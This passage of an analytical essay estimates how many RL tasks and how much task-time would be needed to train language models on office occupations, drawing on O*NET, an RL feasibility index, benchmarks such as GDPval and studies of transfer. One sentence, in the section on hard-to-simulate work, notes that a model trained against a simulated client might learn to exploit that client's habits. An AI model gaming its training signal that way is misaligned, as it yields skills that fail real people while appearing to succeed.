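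Patel later saw an advantage in the low bit count. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he suggests that RL changes a model only as much as the outcome requires, which makes it less likely to overwrite other things the model knows.

These estimates depend on pretraining. Older RL systems started Atari games from scratch and needed enormous amounts of play to learn what a person picks up in minutes, because they had to work out everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen. RL can improve a language model's spreadsheet work if the model sometimes succeeds by chance, but it couldn't teach a model a language this way.

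Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later practise. This raises the pass rate enough for RL to begin. An estimate that counts only graded tasks leaves out the text used in this stage. If the web describes a job badly, a developer may also have to collect records of people doing it. Patel claims that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draft grading criteria. He doesn't support the number, but if it is even roughly right, graded tasks are only part of the data a developer needs.

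Ord and his critic agree that training on narrow scores exercises fewer skills at once than learning to predict varied text. A score on a spreadsheet task, for example, gives no direct signal about drafting a contract. Ord therefore thinks models will gain depth in the areas developers choose and less breadth elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's Atari work, in which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Those systems lacked a language model's general knowledge, so the precedent is weak, and experiments on transfer are needed to settle the question.

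### Where the material comes from

OpenAI didn't have to pay for the 10,700 years of typing in its pretraining data, because people had already written the text for their own reasons. It covered subjects that no developer would have thought to commission. Ord mentions fashion advice, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction. Barnett and colleagues ask readers to imagine having to write the whole corpus by hand before each pretraining run. A developer who wants RL tasks for office work is in much the same position. Someone has to decide that converting old files into polished Word documents is a skill worth teaching, then find people who do it well and build a grader.

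The contrast is less sharp than it was in 2020 because developers now generate some of their pretraining text. But synthetic tasks, unlike synthetic textbook pages, need a grader before they can go into a training set.

A task must also be repeatable. Patel uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding, even though it is often easy to check the outcome, such as whether an order went through. A developer can copy a code repository a thousand times and start a rollout from each copy. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the checkout on its real website, so someone has to build a replica. Patel acknowledges that other causes contribute, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

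Developers can build a replica of a web shop for a model to practise on, but it is much harder to see how a model could practise winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a company. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the same trial with one argument changed. Pretraining text includes plenty of writing about trials and elections, so developers can train a model on descriptions of this work even where they have no good way to let it practise. An estimate that multiplies the number of occupations by a number of tasks assumes that suitable tasks can exist for every occupation, which is doubtful for some.

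### Does RL have a GPT-3 moment ahead?

If Barnett and colleagues' analogy with GPT-3 holds, developers may not need to cover every job in training, because past some scale the model would learn unfamiliar work quickly. So it matters a great deal whether GPT-3 is evidence for such a threshold.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and the largest was GPT-3. The researchers tested them with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with as many examples as fitted in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The weights stayed fixed during these tests, so any learning from the examples happened while the model read the prompt. Larger models did better and generally benefited more from the examples.

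The paper is poor evidence for a threshold in the amount of data, because its eight models differed in size but were trained on the same number of tokens. Brown and colleagues also describe the improvement on most tasks as relatively smooth. GPT-3 looked like a leap partly because it was much larger than its 1.5-billion-weight predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it on a larger and more varied set of text. It still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

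The mechanism is the stronger part of the analogy. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use examples because text sometimes repeats the same small task within a passage, so working out the pattern helps to predict what comes next. RL environments could also reward learning from context if the model had to work out unfamiliar software or an employer's odd filing rules during each rollout. Even ten thousand environments might not reward this kind of learning if they all followed familiar conventions.

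A developer could test this by training copies of one pretrained model on tasks from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts each time, and then testing every copy on occupations missing from all four training sets. If there were a threshold, scores would barely change between the smaller sets and then rise steeply. If each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, more variety would still help, but there would be no particular number of environments to aim for.

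To repeat GPT-3's main finding, the developer would also have to show that copies trained on more environments improve more when given a few examples of an unfamiliar job. Running the experiment with several sizes of pretrained model would help separate the effect of the environments from that of a stronger starting model. The hardest part would be keeping the test occupations new, since bookkeeping, for example, isn't unfamiliar to a model that has practised thousands of invoicing tasks.

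The public evidence falls well short of this. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that RL compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain a model gets from using 100 times as much compute when answering. He attributes the large gains so far to RL's very low starting point. That would suggest diminishing returns with no jump ahead, but the charts can't isolate the effect of more varied tasks. Epoch AI thinks better and more diverse environments have probably improved the returns since o1 and o3, and notes that much of the work since then has gone into new domains.

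Patel calls it an open empirical question whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a fully general intelligence. He takes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a hint that it might not. Amodei said that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, since a failure on longer inputs is weak evidence about whether practice in accounting helps with legal work.

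Without a threshold, developers could still teach common office tasks one group at a time and spread the cost over billions of uses. The amount of data needed would then depend on how many kinds of work they cover and how many tasks each kind requires.

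## Estimating from a list of occupations

An estimate can also start from the work people do rather than from how much computing companies can afford. The US Department of Labor keeps a database of occupations, O*NET, that describes each one in short statements. One statement for accountants is that they prepare adjusting journal entries, which correct a company's books at the end of a month or year. Suppose a developer made a fixed number of tasks for every statement describing work that a model could do at a computer. Multiplying the number of those statements by the tasks per statement and the hours per task would give the task-time of the training set.

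O*NET 30.0, the August 2025 edition, has 17,951 task statements for 894 occupations, or about 20 each. Many describe physical work, so the first step is to remove them.

### The RL Feasibility Index

The RL Feasibility Index, from May 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to rate how practical it would be to build an RL environment for each of the 17,951 statements. Each statement came with the name of its occupation, because the same words can describe very different work. When preparing reports, a statistical assistant mostly formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer has to weigh qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

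The model first classified each statement by whether someone could do the work it described mainly by digital means. The 40.7% of statements that did not qualify scored zero. The model then rated the remaining 10,640 statements from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a 1 means | What a 10 means | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the result, and they disagree | A program can check it | 4.5 |
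| Simulation | The work needs live markets or people with real stakes | The setting is cheap to copy | 5.4 |
| Available information | The key facts are in people's heads | Everything is on record digitally | 5.5 |
| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 3.7 |
| Length of decision chains | Dozens of decisions depend on one another | There is a single step | 4.4 |
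| Feedback | It is rare and late | It is immediate and specific | 4.6 |
| Access to tools | The software is complex and has no scripting | The work is all text or code | 6.1 |
| Output | There is nothing to inspect | There is a self-contained product | 6.4 |

The eight ratings count equally towards a score out of 100. Statements that passed the physical gate averaged 45.5. An occupation's score is an average over its statements, weighted by O*NET's ratings of how important each one is to the job. If the n statements have importance ratings m₁ to mₙ and scores s₁ to sₙ, then

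occupation score = (m₁s₁ + … + mₙsₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Occupations score between 0 and 71, with an average of 27. Railroad conductors, gas plant operators and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling score fairly high because their work has clear outcomes and quick feedback. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists score much lower, although language models can help them with much of their writing. Jobs that consist of physical work score near zero.

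The creators drew up the scoring rules with RL experts and checked their method against confirmed cases of AI deployment. They haven't yet compared the model's ratings with ratings by human specialists, which they list as a next step. A single factor explains 65% of the variation in the eight ratings, which is a reason for caution. Work that is easy to check may well be easy to simulate too, but the same pattern would appear if the model's first rating of a statement influenced the other seven, since it wrote all eight in one response. The rules also required it to count methods that might plausibly arrive within five years, so a high score doesn't mean that a developer could build the environment today.

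Counting statements requires only the physical gate, which is probably the most reliable part of the index. Across all statements, the index correlates at 0.88 with an older measure of how much language models could speed up each task. Among statements that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.15, so the two measures agree mainly on which work is physical.

Even so, other researchers count far fewer statements as computer work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, find 5,806 statements that involve using a computer, in 743 occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) narrows a version of O*NET with 18,796 statements in 923 occupations to 2,131 statements in 287 computer-related occupations. Using the first count instead of 10,640 would cut the estimate by almost half, and using the second would cut it by four-fifths.

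### The base case

The illustrative base case assumes 100 varied tasks for each of the 10,640 statements, with an average task taking a skilled person seven hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives that average for the office tasks OpenAI uses to test its models. The total is 1.06 million tasks and about 7.5 million hours, which is 850 years of nonstop work or 3,700 working years. The table repeats the calculation with 10 and 1,000 tasks per statement.

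| Tasks per statement | Tasks | Task-time in hours | Continuous years | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 106,400 | 745,000 | 85 | 370 |
| 100 | 1.06 million | 7.5 million | 850 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 million | 74.5 million | 8,500 | 37,000 |

No published source gives the number of tasks a statement needs, and 100 is a round number. For adjusting journal entries, ten tasks might cover the standard cases, such as a bill that hasn't arrived yet, rent paid in advance or a sale recorded in the wrong month. A hundred could cover those cases in a shop, a charity and a building firm, along with missing receipts and earlier mistakes. A thousand could also include rarer problems, such as merging the books of two companies that use different currencies.

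The index weakly suggests that ten would often be too few. Variability has the lowest average of the eight dimensions, 3.7, which means that two cases of the same work tend to differ a lot. But nobody has worked out how to convert such a rating into a number of tasks.

The assumption of 100 tasks per statement can also be judged by looking at a single occupation. The base case averages about 1,200 tasks per occupation, or 8,300 hours of practice. That is a little over four working years, close to the minimum of four years' experience that OpenAI required of the professionals who wrote its GDPval tasks. With ten tasks per statement, the model would get five months of practice per occupation, and with a thousand it would get 42 years, a whole career. 100 therefore seems sensible, but only if a model and a person need similar amounts of practice. A model may need less because it has already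 read so much, or more because it learns less from each attempt.

Public training runs don't establish how many tasks each occupation would need either. Qwen3's developers used 3,995 problems for its reasoning stage, and DeepSeek used 26,000 for maths alone. If every occupation needed as many tasks as DeepSeek used for maths, the total would be 23 million, but most of those problems were much shorter than a day's work.

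### How long a task takes

The seven-hour figure matters as much as the number of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other collections of professional tasks that researchers use to test models. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers three well-paid office jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients. The last column of the table shows the base case recalculated with each average.

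| Collection | Tasks | Kind of work | Average human time | Base case, continuous years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | about 2 hours | 240 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 44 mostly digital occupations | about 7 hours | 850 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelance projects, mostly visual or multimedia | about 29 hours | 3,500 |

GDPval's seven-hour figure is less certain than it looks. An appendix table in the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues gives an average of 8.6 hours and a median of 4 for the full set of 1,320 tasks. For the 220 public tasks, the paper reports 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but a few very long tasks strongly influence it. The longest took 605 hours, which alone raises the average for the full set by almost half an hour.

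*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses newer expert times for the 220 public tasks, with a median of 2.3 hours, compared with OpenAI's median of 5 hours. If the average fell by as much as the median, the base case would shrink to about 400 continuous years. For 83 further tasks in 36 other occupations, the paper reports a median of 4 hours. It also reports that experts who used AI took about 23% less time, so task-time can fall because people get better tools, even if a model needs just as much practice as before.

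Each collection also leaves out part of the work it represents. OpenAI chose occupations with large total wages in which at least 60% of the work is digital, but excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. It also excluded tasks that looked like they would take five minutes. Office workers do many of these each day, so the average length of a task in real work may be well below seven hours.

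APEX-Agents has more realistic clutter, including duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. But it covers only three jobs, and its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Only some of the tasks have measured times.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the longest tasks, with a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, based on the hours freelancers said they spent. It excludes work that requires a team or contact with the client, and work whose success takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The tasks cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers found most of the projects. Many are animations, product designs or 3D models, which take a lot of fiddly work, so 29 hours would be a poor estimate of the average task length in bookkeeping or customer service.

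Longer tasks also tend to be harder to grade. People judge every result in the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues consider automatic evaluation of such work infeasible for now. Experts grading GDPval took over an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. In the base case, with 64 rollouts per task, the model would produce 68 million pieces of work. If a person spent an hour grading each one, the grading would take 34,000 working years, nine times the task-time of the whole set. The base case therefore depends on automatic graders that nobody has yet built for many of these jobs.

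### Broad and narrow statements

O*NET is a database for describing jobs, and its task statements were never meant to be equal units of learning. One statement may cover filling in a form and another running a department. Partly for this reason, Mazeika and colleagues decided against using O*NET to classify their freelance projects. They argue that its occupations describe long-term responsibilities and that even its most detailed list of activities has items as generic as "Retrieve information from electronic sources".

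Nobody has measured how many tasks a statement needs on average. If the average is 100, the total is still right, because the extra tasks for narrow statements make up for the shortage for broad ones. A developer could then move tasks from the narrow statements to the broad ones without changing the total.

Overlap between statements is a better reason to doubt the total. An analyst producing a sales forecast may collect figures, build a spreadsheet and write a summary, and O*NET may list each of these separately. Patwardhan and colleagues found that most GDPval tasks involve several O*NET statements. If the average task covered three statements, practicing each statement 100 times would take only about 355,000 tasks.

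Skills also recur across occupations. Wang and colleagues matched 72,342 tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to O*NET's categories. The tasks covered 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) but 35 of 41 skills (85.4%), which suggests that quite different jobs need the same skills. The categories are very broad, though. The skills are general activities such as "getting information", which would include both finding a court ruling and finding a fault in a power station. Knowing how to do the first probably doesn't help much with the second.

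### Is a job a bundle of tasks?

A worker could be good at every item on the list and still be bad at the job. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues this from its author's experience with two software projects. In the first, three people spent four months building an early version of what became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up.

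In the second project, a team that grew to dozens of engineers worked for ten years, putting in roughly 100 person-years. The project required skills that had hardly mattered in the first. A senior engineer had to read a month of fault reports and find one change that would prevent a whole category of faults. After the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding what it was good at and then several years rebuilding the product around that.

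Engineers also learned things from one piece of work that they needed for another. While writing one part of the program, an engineer might discover a useful way to test it, or notice something about the data. Twenty such discoveries could lead the team to rethink its whole approach. The essay argues that these discoveries would be lost if a separate AI agent did each piece and kept no memory of it.

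Epoch AI describes a related problem from its own work. Its staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If a model learned to write better questions, asking good follow-up questions during the conversation would become the hard part of the job. A task list drawn up beforehand might omit follow-up questions because nobody had thought of them as a separate task.

Some professional work is smaller in scale than the second software project. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay who researches language models replied that an average project in that field lasts three or four months, and that even major ones can usually be divided into parts. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the objection applies more strongly to some occupations than to others.

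Suppose a developer also added ten year-long projects for every occupation to the base case. That would add only 8,940 tasks, less than 1% of the total, but nearly 18 million hours, more than tripling the task-time from 850 to 2,900 continuous years. A project on the scale of the ten-year one contains about 200,000 hours, so 37 of them would match the task-time of the base case. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much task-time it would take to teach project skills.

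Adding projects may still not be enough. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, points out that most work lasting months requires collaboration, while all the tasks in its test suite are self-contained (METR, 2026). A training project might therefore need simulated colleagues who misunderstand instructions or change their minds, because a model could learn much less from an equally long project that it completes alone.

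### Differences between employers

Two companies may want the same journal entry done differently. One might require a manager's approval above a certain amount, and another might use its own names for accounts. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks in all three collections leave out the policies, processes and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. If a model needed separate training for each workplace, as with Patel's laboratories, ten extra tasks per statement for each of 1,000 employers would bring the total to about 100 times the base case. That figure is a little too high, because no employer has every occupation.

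Alternatively, a developer could teach the model to find and follow local rules. The developer could spread the 100 tasks for each statement over many invented companies, give each company a handbook and some old files, and reward the model for doing the work that company's way. The base case would stay the same size, but the tasks would take more labour to build.

An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues suggests that finding out what an employer wants is a separate skill. They shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Practice might fix much of this when the missing details are somewhere in the files, but it would help less with rules that nobody has written down.

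### Work that is hard to simulate

A developer may be unable to build a useful environment for an occupation even if it passes the physical gate. For example, Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, yet the RL Feasibility Index gives chief executives low scores. A chief executive can announce a new strategy by email, but its results depend on how staff, customers and competitors respond over several years.

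The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this affects long projects more generally. The task may be unclear, the goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result was good. In such cases a developer has no obvious way to write the grader, even with a perfect copy of the software.

Some of this work could still become trainable if a second language model played the client or colleague. That seems reasonable for a routine complaint, where the facts are on file and the customer wants a refund. It is riskier for a negotiation, because the model being trained might learn to exploit habits of the simulated client that a real person may not share.

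One could instead remove the difficult statements from the estimate. About a quarter of all O*NET statements, some 4,500, score above 48.7 on the index. Keeping only those would reduce the base case to 360 continuous years, but the smaller training set would cover less of each job, so the goal would be narrower.

### Comparison with the compute-based figure

The central case based on training compute was 59 million tasks, or 13,400 continuous years of task-time. That is 55 times as many tasks and 16 times as much task-time as in the base case here. The ratios differ because tasks take two hours in the compute-based case and seven hours in the occupation-based one.

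Most of the gap arises because the compute-based figure shows how much practice a budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow, which may be far more than the work requires. If an hour of task-time takes the same amount of computation in both cases, training on the entire list would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6% of the budget, so a developer would run out of tasks long before running out of compute.

The developer would need about 1,600 tasks per statement, instead of 100, to use the whole budget, and about 700 to match Barnett and colleagues' 6,000 years. Neither number is absurd for work as varied as law or engineering, so the gap between the methods is smaller than the uncertainty about how many tasks a statement needs.

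The occupation-based estimate itself ranges from five continuous years to 35,000. The low figure comes from 2,131 statements, with ten tasks per statement and two hours per task, and the high figure from 10,640 statements, with 1,000 tasks per statement and 29 hours per task. All these totals count a payroll clerk's spreadsheets and a bookkeeper's as separate things to learn, so they would be smaller if practice in one job helped with the other.

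## Allowing for transfer between tasks

Allowing for skills that occupations share lowers the base-case total, but allowing for differences between employers raises it.

Suppose each group of g O*NET statements has a share s of its content in common, so the developer teaches that part once per group instead of g times. Suppose also that the model needs m extra tasks per statement for each of e employers. We then multiply the base case by

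transfer factor = (1 − s) + s / g + (e × m) / 100

where 100 is the number of tasks per statement in the base case. If groups of 20 statements have half their content in common and employers need no separate practice, the factor is about 0.53. Getting it down to one tenth would require the 20 statements to share about 95% of their content. At the other extreme, the earlier example of ten extra tasks for each of 1,000 employers gives a factor of about 100. The table applies this range to the base case. All the figures are illustrative.

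| Transfer factor | Tasks | Continuous years | Working years | Share of a 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106,000 | 85 | 370 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.06 million | 850 | 3,700 | 6% |
| 10 | 10.6 million | 8,500 | 37,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 106 million | 85,000 | 370,000 | 630% |

The highest total is 1,000 times the lowest, while the earlier estimates varied the tasks per statement by a factor of 100 and the hours per task by a factor of about 15. These uncertainties overlap, because 100 tasks are enough for a statement only if practice on them carries over to new cases. The last column assumes that an hour of task-time takes as much computation as in the compute-based central case. With a factor of 100, the developer would run out of computing power long before the model had practised everything.

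### Adding environments

If skills transfer, a model trained on more kinds of task should do better on kinds it wasn't trained on. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 small programs, each of which generates an unlimited supply of one kind of problem, such as sorting a list, filling in a Sudoku grid or finding an integral. They set aside 50 programs for testing and used RL to train each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each collection included all the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise identical. All four models did better on the 50 unseen kinds of problem as the collection grew.

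A single program can generate more problems than a training run could use, so the improvement must have come from variety. Zeng and colleagues note a similarity to earlier research by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), who trained game-playing programs on computer-generated levels.

Zeng and colleagues also took a small model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 ordinary RL problems and trained it on puzzles from all 400 programs. Its average score on six tests of maths, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing with the ordinary problems added only 0.5 points and took more than three times as much computing time. This is encouraging because the puzzles have little in common with most of the test questions. But the gain was modest, and none of the tests involved operating software or dealing with a customer.

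In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to office work, in which a model uses tools to search for information or change records in a database. They trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on database work, web search, requests that take several exchanges, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, steeply up to 500 environments and more slowly after that. Half of that gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

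*EnvFactory* (2026) also describes diminishing returns, but on weaker evidence. It reports a larger gain from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

A developer who adds environments usually adds tasks as well, which makes it hard to tell which helped. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, varied the two separately. They had a language model write 458,752 tasks and 64 imitation apps for shopping, music, finance and other uses. They trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of these apps and tasks, and tested them on unfamiliar apps.

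With 64 to 512 training tasks, a model with 9 billion weights did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, it clearly did best when they were spread over all 64 apps. However, the models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every combination would have been too expensive.

Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula. If A is the number of apps, T the number of task instructions per app, S the number of starting databases per instruction and D the amount of data in each database, then

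score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and a score of 1 matches the best results any trained model achieved. The part before the multiplication sign sets a ceiling, and the part after it describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as T grows.

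The ceiling is 0.67 for eight apps and 0.80 for 64 apps, with the constants for the 9-billion-weight model, one database per instruction and a moderate amount of data. So 64 apps with 30 tasks each, about 1,900 tasks in total, would do as well as eight apps with unlimited tasks. If occupations behave like these apps, adding more tasks for some occupations can't make up for leaving many others out.

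The formula predicted the results of larger training runs with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a version that used only the number of tasks. Oddly, it implies that doubling the data in each database raises the ceiling as much as doubling the number of apps. This may hold for the small ranges that Szot and colleagues tried, but it seems unlikely that a developer could cover new occupations by filling the old databases with more irrelevant orders and addresses. They warn that they have validated the formula on only one set of generated data.

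The right mix may also matter less for larger models. Szot and colleagues compared two sets of 32,768 tasks, one with 32 apps and the other with 64 apps and more varied databases. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks across several apps, the more varied set improved the score by 6.6 points for a model with 4 billion weights, 3.2 points for one with 9 billion and only 0.3 points for one with 27 billion. The largest model had scored 61.5% before this training, so it had probably already learned much of what the extra variety could teach from pretraining and earlier practice. Frontier models are larger still, so experiments on small models may overstate how many environments frontier models need.

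### How much carries over

A rising score on unseen tasks shows that some skill transfers, but we also need to know how large that rise is relative to the gain on the training tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were a web shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world.

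| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the others | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 51 points | 3.3 points | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 41 points | 3.4 points | 8% |

We calculated the percentages and the averages in the first column of gains from Xi and colleagues' results. If we treated 8% as the shared content s in the formula above, the transfer factor would be at least 0.92, only slightly below one.

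That is probably too pessimistic, because each model had been trained in only one environment, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that training in a single environment teaches general skills poorly. Transfer was much stronger within an environment. Training the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from about 17% to 78%.

Transfer also varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Practice with the search engine improved the larger model's shopping score by 18 points, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Practice in the grid world cut the same model's shopping score from 29% to 10%. The grid world shows the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

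A developer could avoid some of this harm by training on several environments together or one after another. When Xi and colleagues trained the shopping model on the crafting game, it scored 82.5% on crafting, slightly above the 80.9% of a model trained on crafting alone, and its shopping score fell by only 0.2 points. These results are more encouraging than the old Atari experiments that Ord cites, in which learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. They suggest that developers can add kinds of work one at a time without the model losing much of what it already knows, although in longer sequences, models forgot more of what they had learned in some environments.

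The amount of transfer also depends on how difficult the new task is. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights practised on 3,315 tasks in 526 generated environments, and its overall score on a separate test of tool use rose from 54% to 66%. It gained 27 points on the simplest questions, which needed the fewest tool calls, but only 1 point on the hardest. The result for the hardest questions is more relevant to the base case, in which an average task takes a person seven hours.

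Practice with tools can even make a model worse at other computer work. Dong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model from *EnvScaler* (2026), another project that trains models in generated environments. It did worse than its starting model on software engineering tests and one command-line test. Dong and colleagues' own model improved on the same tests, so the choice of environments seems to matter a great deal.

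In at least one experiment, variety in coding practice helped with maths. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread across four kinds of exercise led to better results on maths tests than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems.

Transfer in the opposite direction may be weaker. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. The founder may have had a commercial reason to prefer other tasks, and gave no measurements. Another interviewee wanted tasks to resemble one another and draw on common skills. In a training set for office work, the model might practise reading a table, checking dates and asking for missing information in many jobs. Such a set would transfer better than one built from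 unrelated puzzles, but it would still need enough variety to keep the model from learning the habits of one company or program.

### New facts and new rules

A transfer factor near 100 requires employers to differ in ways that a model can't learn from practice elsewhere. Some differences are only factual, such as a new employer's customers, suppliers and prices, and a model that knows how to search the company's files can look these up.

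In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), models practised answering questions by searching a fictional world whose facts they could not have learned in pretraining. They then did about as well in a new fictional world, and in one ten times as large. So they had learned how to search and weren't just remembering the answers. A developer therefore shouldn't need a separate set of tasks for every employer's customer list.

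Other differences change what the model is able or allowed to do. An employer may use unfamiliar accounting software, or require two managers to approve a payment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between adding attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under fixed rules, and adding worlds with different rules. It argues that language-model agents' performance often collapses when the rules change. The collapse in shopping performance after grid-world practice is an example, since the model had lost the list of actions it relied on.

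Documentation can help with some changes of this kind. In Szot and colleagues' experiments, the models could list the available apps and look up the instructions for each function. After practising with other apps, a model with 9 billion weights completed 63% of the tasks in four new apps, up from 1.5%. It had learned how to work out unfamiliar apps of that sort. It might learn to use an employer's handbook in much the same way.

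Unwritten rules are harder, and they could account for most of the total even if they are fairly rare. Suppose nine in ten O*NET statements need no practice for particular employers, while each of the rest needs ten extra tasks at each of 1,000 employers. The transfer factor would be about 11. No developer is likely to build those tasks in advance. It would be more practical to have a person explain the rules when the model starts work, or to leave that part of the job to people.

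### Reading transfer from public scores

Experiments on small models can't show how well the largest ones transfer their skills. Public tests of professional work include the largest models, and scores have been rising quickly. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that the best model on GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced work that experts judged at least as good as a professional's on 74% of tasks. The best score on APEX-Agents, which tests work in banking, consulting and law, was 30%.

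The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. The score is the share of freelance projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. One project was to redesign an engagement ring with a differently cut stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures. Developers seem unlikely to have bought many training tasks for jewellery, so some of the improvement may well come from transfer.

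But there are other explanations. A developer could have bought tasks in general 3D modelling, which would require much less transfer to jewellery. Testing conditions also became more favourable. The Center for AI Safety now gives a model up to 24 hours per project and adds a second agent that criticises drafts. Claude Fable 5, which achieved the 15.8%, had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because the model costs more to run. The 15.8% also represents only about 38 successes in 240 projects.

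GDPval is even harder to interpret, because its tasks resemble the office work that developers have been buying environments for. A score of 74% could come from a few thousand training tasks that transferred very well or a few hundred thousand that transferred poorly. To estimate a transfer factor, we would need to know both how much the model's score rose and how many similar tasks it had practised, and developers don't publish the second number.

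Models' slow progress in operating ordinary software might be evidence that transfer is weak. Intensive practice at coding didn't make them equally good at ordering goods or filling in forms on a screen. Patel attributes the lag partly to poor "grindability", his term in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* for the repeatability discussed earlier. If he is right, models improve much less at work they can't practise repeatedly, however much they practise other work.

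Screens pose other problems, though. Patel notes that an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text. A model might also have learned how to place an order and still misread the page, so weak transfer alone can't explain the slow progress.

Training designed for on-screen tasks does seem to help. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement as the number of generated app environments used for training rose from 240 to 969. However, the 149 test environments were also generated, using instructions from an existing benchmark, so they provide little evidence about performance on unrelated commercial software.

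It is also unclear whether practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. Amodei's remark about context lengths doesn't settle this, because it was about the length of a model's input, not the length of a job. A model may need to read a thousand pages to answer one question, or spend days on a project with few documents.

The Center for AI Safety made a more direct comparison with the Remote Labor Index and found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. This is evidence against a general barrier between short and long work, although models succeeded on few projects and the projects differed greatly in kind. *Agent World Model*'s small gain on its hardest questions suggests there is such a barrier. Neither result shows how well a model would keep a company's accounts for a whole year.

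### Escape velocity

One side in the 2025 online exchange about training data suggested that transfer might grow stronger as training became more varied. Each new skill would need less practice than the last, until a model could learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, as a person can. Proponents called this a kind of "escape velocity". If it happened, once developers had trained a model extensively on enough occupations, they could cover the rest with very little further training.

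A simple formula shows how much this could save. Let the number of tasks needed for the kth kind of work be

tasks = 100 × k^(−a)

where a measures how quickly the requirement falls. If a is zero, there is no transfer and every kind of work needs 100 tasks. The table applies the formula to the 10,640 O*NET statements in the base case. The values of a are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true value.

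| a | Tasks for the last statement | Total tasks | Continuous years | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.06 million | 850 | 1 |
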